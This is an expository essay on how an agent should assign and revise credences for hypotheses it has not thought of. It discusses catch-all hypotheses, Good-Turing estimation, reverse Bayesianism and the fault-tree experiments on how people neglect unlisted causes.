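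The agent could instead let $x$ range over an interval. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) thinks this approach, known as imprecise probability, is worth exploring for the catch-all. But if the interval is wide enough to reflect the agent's ignorance, the agent learns nothing from the experiment. Letting $x$ lie anywhere from 0 to 1 turns the catch-all's definite credence of 0.2 into a range, from 0 to 0.95 if the experiment yields $E$ and from 0 to 0.20 if it doesn't.

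More data makes this worse. Suppose the only listed hypothesis is that a coin is fair, with credence 0.8, and the catch-all has the other 0.2. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, every exact sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The catch-all includes a hypothesis that predicts the observed sequence with certainty, so after ten tosses the upper limit on the catch-all's credence is above 0.99, even if the sequence looks ordinary.

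To learn anything, the agent has to narrow the interval. If $x$ lies between 0.005 and 0.05, the catch-all's posterior in the original example lies between 0.08 and 0.48, which is informative enough to act on. But the agent needs some reason for those limits. It could assign each of the experiment's twenty possible results a probability of 0.05 given the catch-all. That would treat the catch-all as an ordinary hypothesis on which all results are equally likely, and the agent would get a different answer if it divided the possible results more finely.

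### Describing the missing hypotheses vaguely

De Canson thinks agents know more about hypotheses they can't state than critics claim. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories is given a wrapped book and considers only that it might be a novel or a poetry collection. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is neither. A physicist who knows how many theories her predecessors discarded likewise has reason to put a lot of credence on theories nobody has formulated.

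It can also be hard to say what a stated hypothesis predicts. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, but the best astronomers of the sixteenth century saw no shift. Salmon explains that the probability of this result on Copernicus's theory depended on how far away the stars were, and nobody then had a reasonable way to tell. So the catch-all differs from other hypotheses in degree, and de Canson seems right that a lack of content is no reason to ban it. Her physicist, though, has evidence only about the catch-all's prior. She can't use a long list of discarded theories to work out how probable tomorrow's measurement is on the theory that will replace hers.

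The recipient of the book does better because "some other kind of book" is already a fairly narrow class. Steele and Stefánsson build on this sort of narrowing. They doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because an agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities before it could subtract the ones it had already thought of. They allow the agent a subjective catch-all, which stands for a broad class of possibilities that it suspects it has left out and may later be able to spell out. To adapt one of their examples, a tenant worried about the rent might set aside some credence for "other ways my landlord could affect where I live", and later realise that he could sell the flat. They also suggest that an agent can reasonably expect such gaps in any situation at least as complex as those where it has missed something before.

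A class that narrow can have a usable likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors can add to the possible causes of patients' symptoms. Suppose $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two known diseases and the catch-all is an infection nobody has described yet. If 3 in 100 of the infections that doctors identified in recent decades cause the patient's main symptom, 0.03 is a sensible value for $x$, and the credence in an undescribed infection rises from 0.2 to 0.35.

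The drawback is that the list is no longer exhaustive. If a poison is making the patient ill, the doctor's credences sum to 1 over hypotheses that don't include it. She can add another catch-all for unknown poisons, but she can't add one for kinds of causes she has never thought of. For most practical purposes, this approach still looks like the best available option, since it gives up only the part of the catch-all that the agent couldn't use.

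### Belief functions for an open world

The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a different way of representing belief in the 1960s and 1970s. The agent divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of hypotheses. Mass on the set {malaria, typhoid} supports "one of these two" without favouring either. The agent's belief in a set is the mass on that set and everything inside it:

$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq B \subseteq A} m(B).$$

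To combine two independent sources, the agent multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the hypotheses their two sets share. If the sets share none, the product goes to the empty set. Shafer assumed the list of hypotheses was complete, so he set this mass to zero and scaled up the rest. Philippe Smets, a Belgian doctor and statistician, proposed keeping the mass on the empty set. Under his open-world interpretation, he treated it as support for the truth not being on the list.

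A well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows the difference. One doctor puts 0.99 on meningitis, another puts 0.99 on concussion, and each puts the remaining 0.01 on a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of their values for it is 0.0001. Under Shafer's rule, the agent scales this up to 1 and becomes certain of a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely. Under Smets's rule, the agent puts the other 0.9999 on the empty set, which is a much better reaction.

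This avoids the likelihood problem, since the agent never has to say what an unlisted hypothesis predicts. But it relies on conflict between sources, which can arise because one of them is careless. Sources can also agree and both be wrong, in which case the empty set gets no mass. Worse, combining more sources never reduces the mass on the empty set. If ten doctors each put 0.9 on malaria and 0.1 on typhoid, most people would conclude that the patient has malaria, but the combination puts 0.65 on the empty set. Smets's method for turning masses into decision probabilities then removes that 0.65 and scales up the rest, which makes malaria almost certain. The mass on the empty set is useful as a warning that something is wrong, but it isn't a reserve that affects what the agent chooses.

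### Estimating the chance of something new

With all these methods, the agent must either judge the size of the reserve or do without one. In one kind of problem, the agent can estimate the size from data. Suppose a naturalist has trapped 100 moths from 30 species, 12 of which turned up exactly once. How likely is it that the next moth belongs to a species she hasn't caught?

I. J. Good published an answer in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If $N$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ the number of species seen exactly once, then

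$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{12}{100} = 0.12.$$

The reasoning needs no assumption about how many species there are. Let $p_i$ be the share of species $i$ among the moths that reach the trap. The chance that species $i$ is missing from the first $N-1$ catches and appears in the next is $p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$. The chance that it appears exactly once in $N$ catches is $N$ times as large, because the single catch could come at any of $N$ points. Summing over all species shows that the expected number of species seen exactly once, divided by $N$, equals the chance that the $N$th catch was a new species. This chance changes little with one more moth, so the naturalist can use it for the next catch. The estimate is unreliable for small samples, because it is 1 after one moth and 0 after two of the same species.

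Sandy Zabell, in "Predicting the Unpredictable" (1992), asked what a Bayesian should believe about species she can't name. She can't give a credence to "the third moth is a hawkmoth" if she has never heard of hawkmoths. But she can give one to a pattern, such as "the first and third moths are the same species and the second is different". Zabell's main assumption is that the probability of a pattern depends only on the sizes of the groups in it, so that the odd one out among three moths is equally likely to be the first, second or third. If the chance of a new species also depends only on the number of observations, and the chance of a known species only on that number and on how often it has appeared, the rule has to be

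$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{\theta}{N+\theta}, \qquad P(\text{species } i) = \frac{n_i}{N+\theta},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times species $i$ has appeared and $\theta$ measures how much novelty the agent expects. Zabell traced the idea to a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

The naturalist still has to choose $\theta$, but she can use her data to do so. With a $\theta$ of 2, she should have expected about 8 species among 100 moths, far fewer than the 30 she found. A $\theta$ of 14 fits, and it gives a chance of 14/114, or about 0.12, that the next moth belongs to a new species. This agrees with the Good-Turing estimate.

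Statisticians know the same rule as the Chinese restaurant process, after a story in which customers enter a restaurant with endless tables. Each joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people there, or starts a new one with probability proportional to $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 1 and four customers sit at two tables, three at one and one at the other, the next customer joins them with probabilities 3/5 and 1/5 and starts a new table with probability 1/5. In a common extension, the chance of a new table also rises with the number of tables $K$:

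$$P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\theta + \alpha K}{N + \theta}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the fifth customer has a 2/5 chance of starting a new table. This suits an agent that expects more surprises when past ones have been frequent.

The restaurant is mainly useful as a model of causes. Each table is a cause, and the people at it are the observations it produced. To decide whether a fifth observation has a new cause, the agent needs the observation's probability given a cause it hasn't met, which is the same quantity as the catch-all's $x$. In practice statisticians supply a base distribution, which describes what causes in general are like, and average the observation's probability over it. Suppose the observation has probability 0.01 given the large table's cause, 0.02 given the small table's, and 0.05 on average over the base distribution. With $\alpha$ at zero,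 the posteriors are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so a new cause is the most probable of the three. The calculation works because the agent wrote the base distribution in its present vocabulary. A new table can therefore be a cause with an unfamiliar temperature or location, but not one with a property for which the agent has no variable.

### Why theories are harder to count than moths

If past theories are treated like species of moth in a sample, the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next theory somebody proposes will be new. Scientists rarely arrive at the same theory twice under different names, so nearly every theory in the record appears only once and the estimate is close to 1. But the agent wanted the probability that the true theory is one nobody has proposed, which this estimate doesn't provide.

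With moths, these questions coincide because a naturalist can identify the species of each moth in the trap, whereas a scientist can't tell from an observation which theory is true of it. Before general relativity, astronomers could not have recorded Mercury's odd orbit as an instance of something new. If an unlisted theory is true, it was also true of all the earlier observations.

Zabell's assumption about patterns fails for theories too. The order in which moths arrive at a trap hardly matters, but theories build on each other, and Einstein could not have developed relativity before there was a theory of electromagnetism to reconcile with mechanics. Even the naturalist's count can turn out wrong when her concepts change. In 2004 Paul Hebert and colleagues argued from DNA, caterpillars and the caterpillars' food plants that a Costa Rican butterfly that naturalists had treated as one species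 was really ten. Anyone who had caught it ten times would have to revise both the number of species seen once and the estimate based on that number.

An agent can still use frequencies if it counts something closer to the question. Salmon thought of priors as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed, and the same approach works for lists of hypotheses. Suppose a hospital team listed the possible causes in each of 40 difficult cases, and in 6 of them the cause turned out not to be on the list. For the next such case, it is reasonable to give the catch-all about 0.15. That is probably a little low, because the count omits cases the team never solved, which are the most likely to have had an unlisted cause.

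Fundamental science has too few settled cases for this to work well, so the agent has to rely on rough figures such as those based on Newton-Smith's 200 years. How much credence to reserve then depends on what the agent needs from the theory. A theory is at least as likely to be false today as it is to be found false within 200 years, so an agent asking whether it is exactly true should reserve the full 95%. For a ten-year project that fails only if scientists replace the theory in that time, the agent can reserve the much lower figure for a single decade, and even less if the project depends only on predictions that a successor would probably keep.

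## Redistributing credence when a new hypothesis or concept arrives

Even an agent that has kept some credence in reserve for missing hypotheses must, when somebody formulates one, choose a credence for it and decide which old credences to lower. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She can't find out which film is showing without going there. She thinks it must be a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that it could be a drama.

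### Why conditionalisation gives no answer

Conditionalisation applies only when an agent learns a proposition it already had a credence in. The film-goer knows only that the film might be a drama, and she had no credences conditional on its being one, so she can't conditionalise. Treating her earlier credence that it was a drama as zero doesn't help, because conditionalisation would then keep it at zero however many posters for dramas she saw in the foyer.

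*Updating without evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2023) addresses a different weakness in the standard account. As Schwarz explains in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, that account assumes that an agent is certain to update on a proposition if it is true and certain not to if it is false, and real agents aren't that sensitive. But even a perfectly sensitive film-goer would have no credence to update in the hypothesis that the film is a drama.

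A related difficulty concerns evidence that the agent already has. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that such evidence can't confirm anything by conditionalisation. If an agent is already certain of $E$, then $P(E)$ and $P(E \mid H)$ are both 1, so

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} = P(H).$$

By this reasoning, the oddity in Mercury's orbit could not have raised anyone's credence in general relativity. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that the theory is confirmed in such cases by the discovery that it entails the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic, but note that such solutions assume the agent already has a credence in the theory, so the agent must first solve the problem of new theories.

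### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When awareness grows, the agent keeps the ratios among its old credences. If $P$ is its credence before and $P^+$ its credence afterwards, then for any two incompatible old hypotheses $A$ and $B$ with credence above zero,

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

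Suppose the film-goer's credence was 0.8 in a thriller and 0.2 in a comedy. If she now gives a drama 0.5, the others fall to 0.4 and 0.1. If she gives it 0.1, they fall to 0.72 and 0.18. Either way, a thriller stays four times as likely as a comedy. If she later learns that the film isn't a drama, conditionalising on that takes her back to 0.8 and 0.2. The rule gets its name from reversing this step.

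Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to "basic" propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". Without this restriction, the rule would also fix the ratio of her credence in "thriller" to her credence in "not a thriller". Those two credences always sum to 1, so her credence in "thriller" could never fall to make room for a new possibility.

The philosopher Richard Bradley applies a stricter form of the same idea to refinement. Someone who gives cold and cloudy weather a credence of 0.2, and then realises that the weather could also be humid or not, must give the humid and non-humid versions credences that add up to 0.2. He argues that finding one's categories too coarse is not evidence about the categories themselves.

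The rule leaves a lot open. It doesn't fix the newcomer's own credence, and in Karni and Vierø's model, where states are built from acts and their consequences, one new consequence can create several new states. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2020), in *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism*, add an assumption they call act independence. With it, the probabilities of the new events are enough to determine the whole revised distribution. The agent still has to get those probabilities from somewhere. (Whether people keep the old ratios in practice is a separate question, for experiments.)

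### Splitting the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn also keep the ratios, but they take the new hypothesis's credence from the catch-all hypothesis. In their example, a food inspector tests dishes for salmonella to judge whether a kitchen is careful or careless. They write the catch-all's prior as a symbol, but I use 0.1 to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

1. At the start, she gives 0.45 each to "careful" and "careless" and 0.1 to the catch-all.
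2. Five dishes out of five test positive. She sets the catch-all aside, conditionalises on the other two hypotheses, and becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless.
3. She thinks of a new hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. She gives it the prior she thinks it should have had from the start, say 0.01, and takes this from the catch-all, which falls to 0.09.
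4. She works out how probable the five positives were on the new hypothesis and conditionalises again, this time on all three.

| | Prior | Probability of five positives | Credence before the new idea | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.45 | 0.0000000001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Careless | 0.45 | 0.00032 | almost 1 | 0.014 |
| Contaminated strips | 0.01 | 1 | – | 0.986 |

The last two columns leave out the catch-all. The ratio of "careless" to "careful" is the same in both, but "careless" has become much less probable, although she has tested no more dishes. The five old results have raised the new hypothesis from about 0.011, its share of the three priors, to 0.986. This illustrates Wenmackers and Romeijn's answer to Glymour, which is that old evidence can confirm a new theory because the agent uses it again once the theory is on the list.

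They acknowledge that the procedure is limited to adding hypotheses about a fixed set of possible observations, and they regard changes to that set as generally more radical. New concepts often change the set, as when naturalists decided that what they had recorded as one species of butterfly was ten. Even the inspector has to redescribe what she saw, from five infected dishes to five dishes that appeared to be infected.

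Some philosophers also object that the procedure counts the evidence twice. The inspector thought of contaminated strips because of the five positives, and then used the same five positives to support the idea.

### How new hypotheses can stop an agent converging

This double use of evidence can do lasting damage. A standard Bayesian with the true hypothesis on its list will, with probability 1, end up with the right probabilities for the next observation. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that the same holds for an open-minded Bayesian once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis, provided that only a limited number of further hypotheses ever arrive. If new hypotheses keep arriving, the result can fail.

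Suppose a coin is fair and the agent already considers that hypothesis. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a new hypothesis under which that exact sequence was certain and the next toss has a 90% chance of heads. The agent gives it a prior of only one in a thousand. But a fair coin had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the sequence, so the agent's credence in the new hypothesis rises to about 0.999, and the agent now expects heads with a probability of about 0.9.

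Further tosses make the whole sequence less and less probable on every listed hypothesis, so another newcomer that fits it perfectly can take over in the same way. Giving each newcomer half the prior of the last one doesn't prevent this, because every extra toss of a fair coin doubles the advantage of a perfect fit. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's construction, the agent's predictions never settle, even though all the priors come from a limited reserve and the waits between newcomers grow steadily longer.

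This is surprising, because the true hypothesis keeps its prior the whole time. But the convergence theorem applies to an agent whose predictions all come from one prior, and this agent rewrites its prior after the fact. The rewritten prior treats the new hypothesis as if it had been there from the start and predicted every toss, but the hypothesis couldn't improve the predictions the agent made before it arrived.

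Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy, borrowed from the theory of online learning, is to make the agent forward-looking. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent treats it as having predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did, so its starting credence equals its prior. Since these priors come from a limited reserve, new hypotheses can't keep distorting the agent's predictions. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, once the agent's hypotheses include the true one, the agent's probabilities for the next observation converge to the true ones with probability 1. They conjecture that the result extends to predictions about the whole future. The proof assumes a scheme that fixes which hypotheses would arrive, and with what credence, after each possible run of data.

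The drawback is that old evidence no longer confirms new theories. A forward-looking inspector would give "contaminated strips" a credence of 0.011 after the five positives, and would need three more positives before she thought it more likely than not. Likewise, Mercury's orbit would not confirm general relativity.

That seems too strict for general relativity, which has no adjustable constant that Einstein could have set to match the orbit, whereas the hypothesis about the coin was made entirely to fit the data. An agent could reasonably give general relativity credit for old evidence and refuse it to the coin hypothesis, but it would have to judge how far each new theory had been tailored to the data, and Sterkenburg and de Heide's guarantee wouldn't apply. The danger is probably smaller in practice than their example suggests because, as they note, investigators normally look for new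 hypotheses only when the existing ones fit badly.

### New ideas that bear on old ones

All these methods preserve the ratios among credences in the old hypotheses, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that a rational agent sometimes should change them. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, and that evening you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends or acquaintances. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now doubt that they are having an affair, and your credence in it has fallen relative to your credence that they are just warm friends.

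Their example of refinement returns to the cinema. The film will be in French or German, and the film-goer, who speaks both badly, realises that her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and so expects easy language. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. For instance, if her credence in easy language is 0.9, and her credence in a thriller is 0.9 given easy language and 0.4 given difficult language, her credence in a thriller should be

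$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.85.$$

Before she thought about language it was 0.8. On Bradley's account it should have stayed there.

Steele and Stefánsson consider several defences of the rule. One is that the film-goer is only correcting sloppy reasoning, since she already knew what the owner was like. They answer that she had never thought of language as something that makes a film easy or difficult, and couldn't have drawn the conclusion without that link. Another is that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once a party is possible. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it would leave the rule with very little to apply to.

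The best reply divides the change into two steps. The agent's awareness grows first, with the ratios intact, and then the agent learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. This seems right about the film-goer, who had one thought and no new evidence, but the two steps may still be useful for organising the calculation. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, accepts that the rule has exceptions but argues that even where it fails it can be part of a general procedure for revising credences.

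Steele and Stefánsson also test a weaker rule, which they call Awareness Rigidity. Let $T^*$ be the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true. The agent's new credences, conditional on $T^*$, should then equal its old ones:

$$P^+(A \mid T^*) = P(A).$$

This may be enough to handle the party. Suppose you gave 0.9 to an affair and 0.1 to their being warm friends, and you now give 0.5 to a party. If there is no party, you can still think an affair is nine times as likely as warm friendship, so the affair gets 0.45 and warm friendship without a party gets 0.05. People who plan your party together are presumably warm friends too, so the total for "warm friends" rises to 0.55.

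But Awareness Rigidity fails in the example of the film's language. In a refinement, one of the old possibilities must still be true, so conditioning on $T^*$ changes nothing and the rule again keeps the film-goer's credence at 0.8. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether Awareness Rigidity can fail in an expansion. They conclude that no general rule separates the credences that awareness growth affects from those it doesn't, although keeping the ratio between two old hypotheses is reasonable when the new idea is irrelevant to the choice between them. Stefánsson argues that rationality places much stricter limits on how an agent may expect to respond to awareness growth that it anticipates.

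### Same credences, different answers

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) gives two cases that are hard for any formal rule. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that the singer is Bob and 0.5 that it is the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you find out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

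| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or the lion | Another tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| After, in the shower | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After, with the coin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Whatever the exact figures, another tenant should take credence from both Bob and the landlord, whereas Stonehenge should take it only from the lion, because the coin is still fair. The old credences are the same in both cases, and so are the logical relations: Bob and the other singer are both tenants, just as the lion and Stonehenge are both tails. A rule based only on credences and logic therefore can't distinguish the cases. Mahtani concludes that a model of awareness growth must include the agent's dispositional attitudes towards propositions the agent isn't yet aware of.

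Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, objects to the ratio rule for another reason. In his example, you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, so you give a third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably give a quarter to each of the four positions, because you would have done so if you had known about all four from the start. You would then think Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although you used to think these equally likely.

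This example is less convincing than Mahtani's. Someone who followed the policy could keep raising her credence that Jan is a liberal by learning names for more kinds of liberal. Pettigrew responds to a similar worry by arguing that nothing determines which political labels are categories and which are subcategories. That is a fair point about politics, but it also makes equal division look arbitrary.

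His broader argument doesn't depend on Jan. He takes six arguments that all support conditionalisation and applies them to awareness growth, where between them they support three different rules: one that allows any new credences, one that sets modest limits, and one that he finds implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains the response to a new idea much less than the response to new evidence. He also notes that some Bayesians don't need a rule for the change, because they think a given body of evidence permits only one set of credences. On their view, when awareness grows, the agent can work out the right credences without using its old ones.

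### Whether all growth is refinement

De Canson thinks much of the trouble comes from how philosophers set up the problem. In most of these models, the agent's credences sum to 1 over the hypotheses it has thought of, whereas on what she calls the orthodox view, they sum to 1 over everything that could be the case. The recipient of the wrapped book, who can think only of novels and poetry, must therefore have a credence in "something else", whether or not she expects to learn about other kinds of book. When she hears of short stories, she splits "something else" into "short stories" and a smaller "something else". The old possibilities already covered everything, so every expansion is a refinement. On this refinement view, awareness grows when the agent becomes better able to tell possibilities apart.

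De Canson's *On Algebra Relativisation* uses the film example to argue against Steele and Stefánsson. If the film-goer's only possibilities are "thriller" and "comedy", she must be certain that the film is one of them, and standard decision theory then implies that she should bet her life on it. De Canson calls this "patently absurd", because someone can be unable to name another genre without thinking that none exists. De Canson would drop the catch-all only for someone who positively believes that no other genre is possible.

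Steele and Stefánsson allow a catch-all hypothesis for an agent who suspects she has missed something. De Canson replies that the film-goer needs one even if she never suspects this. Steele and Stefánsson's model may better describe what people think from moment to moment, but de Canson's is clearly the better guide to how much the film-goer should bet on her list being complete.

The refinement view also makes sense of Mahtani's two examples. The guest in the flat should have kept some credence for other singers, taking it from both Bob and the landlord. The person with the coin should have kept some for other designs on the tails side, taking it only from the lion. But the view doesn't provide a rule for revising credences. Distinguishing difficult from easy language is a refinement on anyone's account, and it still changed the film-goer's credence in a thriller.

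### The film-goer's options

The approaches are easiest to compare if the film-goer also has some old evidence. Suppose she first thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely, and then saw people leaving an earlier showing in tears. She gave this a probability of 0.04 if the film was a thriller and 0.01 if it was a comedy, so her credences became 0.8 and 0.2. Now she thinks of dramas, and gives the tears a probability of 0.6 if the film is a drama. Suppose also that, looking back, she would have started with 0.4 on each of her two original genres, 0.1 on a drama and 0.1 on anything else.

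| | Thriller | Comedy | Drama | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she thinks of dramas | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | – |
| After, for Wenmackers and Romeijn | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | set aside |
| After, for Sterkenburg and de Heide | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.11 | set aside |
| Before, for de Canson | 0.16 | 0.04 | – | 0.80 |
| After, for de Canson | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Every row keeps the ratio of four to one, so Karni, Vierø and Bradley could accept any of them. Steele and Stefánsson would let the film-goer change this ratio if she learned something about the other two genres by thinking of dramas, for example that an owner who shows dramas probably dislikes comedies. Mahtani's coin example suggests another exception. If the film-goer had assumed that any serious film must be a thriller, she should take the credence for the drama from the thriller alone. Pettigrew would probably allow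 her more freedom than any of the others.

Keeping the ratio seems a sensible default unless the film-goer can say why the new idea favours one old hypothesis over another. She should also count the tears in favour of a drama, since she didn't invent the genre to explain them. The figures for de Canson assume that she had guessed a probability of 0.4 for tears after some other kind of film, which is hard to do without being able to name one. But even a rough guess of that sort would have made her doubt the thriller as soon as she saw the tears. The others would have been 80% confident in a thriller until they thought of dramas, which would have been too late if they had already bought a ticket.

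## What people and language models do with possibilities missing from their list

The film-goer's options are rules for what she ought to believe. Psychologists and economists have tested what people do believe when a list of possibilities is incomplete. They usually leave something off the list and measure how much probability people give to anything else, which depends heavily on how the experimenters ask.

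### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and those into more specific causes. Engineers draw fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened, such as a leak from a store of nuclear waste. If they forget a branch, the estimate leaves out everything on it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives a real example, the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

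In 1978 the same three psychologists published an experiment on whether people notice causes missing from a list. They asked students to think of 100 occasions when a car failed to start, delaying its driver by at least a minute, and to estimate how many had each cause. One group of 93 saw six named causes and "all other problems". Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw only three of the named causes. The psychologists warned every group that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

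| Cause (average answers, out of 100) | Full tree | Without starting, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Consistent answer for "all other" | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

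The last row is the sum of the full-tree group's answers for the missing branches and its 7.8 for other problems. Neither of the groups with smaller trees came close to that total.

Removing the starting system, ignition and mischief from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to total 100 gives 43.2 for the battery, 31.6 for fuel, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for everything else. The students who never saw those three branches gave almost exactly these figures (third column), as if they had learned that cars never fail to start for the missing reasons. The last column fits less well, but its 22.7 is still much closer to the 16.7 from the same calculation than to 61.1.

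Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, also did badly. Thirteen who saw the full tree gave 6.0 to "all other problems". Sixteen who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave that category 21.5, when the consistent answer was 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems" and the students only 16%. With groups this small, though, the difference may not mean much.

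In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. This is probably the worse mistake for an engineer, because it means underestimating the total risk.

However, nobody compared the answers with breakdown records, so the experiment shows only that the groups were inconsistent with each other. The students with the full tree may have given too much weight to causes such as mischief just because they saw them in print. The instructions also described the named causes as "major deficiencies", so a student could reasonably infer that anything unnamed was minor.

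### Support theory

The best-known explanation of this pattern is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description $X$ has some support $s(X)$, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ rather than an alternative $A$ is

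$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}.$$

The theory's main assumption is that unpacking a description, or listing its parts, increases its support. "The starting system, the ignition, mischief or something else" has more support than "something other than the battery, the fuel or the engine", although both cover the same causes. Brenner and Koehler call the first kind an explicit disjunction and the second an implicit one.

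The fault-tree answers allow a rough estimate of how much support causes lose when they are left unnamed. If each named cause has support equal to its share in the full tree, the battery, fuel and engine have 53.3 between them, and "all other problems" needs support of about 8.7 to get 14.0 out of 100 against them. The same causes had 46.8 when listed separately, so leaving them unnamed removed about 81% of their support. In the other pruned tree, the unnamed causes had support of 11.5, compared with 61.1 in the full tree, which is also a loss of about 81%. For the mechanics, the loss was about 65%.

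Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. People judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked into specific possibilities, and less probable when the alternative is unpacked. If they judge several causes one at a time, each against everything else, their answers add up to more than 1 because the other causes aren't named. The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities. The fault-tree study asked for frequencies, so it may understate the problem.

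The equation implies that the probabilities of a hypothesis and its alternative sum to 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both above and below 1, and revised the equation to treat the hypothesis people are asked about differently from the alternative. If they are right, people's estimates of how likely the cause is to be on this list and how likely it is to be missing can fail to sum to 1.

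### Getting people to leave more room

How to correct the effect depends on why it happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability: people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and unlisted causes don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to, since someone who doesn't see "ignition" on the tree may count a worn spark plug as an engine problem. The third is credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. To separate these, they varied how credible the tree's cover story was and, separately, had people come up with causes of a fault. If credibility were the whole explanation, people could fairly infer a low figure for "all other problems" from a list they trusted, and telling them how the list was made would be enough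 to correct the effect.

If the problem is availability, the obvious remedy is to list specific possibilities within the remainder before judging how likely it is. This works on people with relevant experience. Among 32 men who had planned searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways a lost person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that he was outside it than those who first considered how he could still be inside.

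But unpacking can also make estimates too high. Most of the search planners gave their separate scenarios probabilities that added up to too much. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar effect in public debate. When biologists raised the remote possibility that new laboratory organisms might escape, the discussion made the danger seem greater, regardless of the evidence. Unpacking also can't help a person list a cause she has no concept of.

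A record of past misses, like the hospital team's count of unlisted causes, avoids both problems. Without one, people tend to reserve far too little probability for possibilities they haven't listed. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time.

### An urn with hidden prizes

The fault-tree studies compare groups of people who saw different lists. Testing reverse Bayesianism, the rule that the ratios among old credences should stay the same, requires following the same people before and after a surprise. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) report what they believe are the first experiments of this kind.

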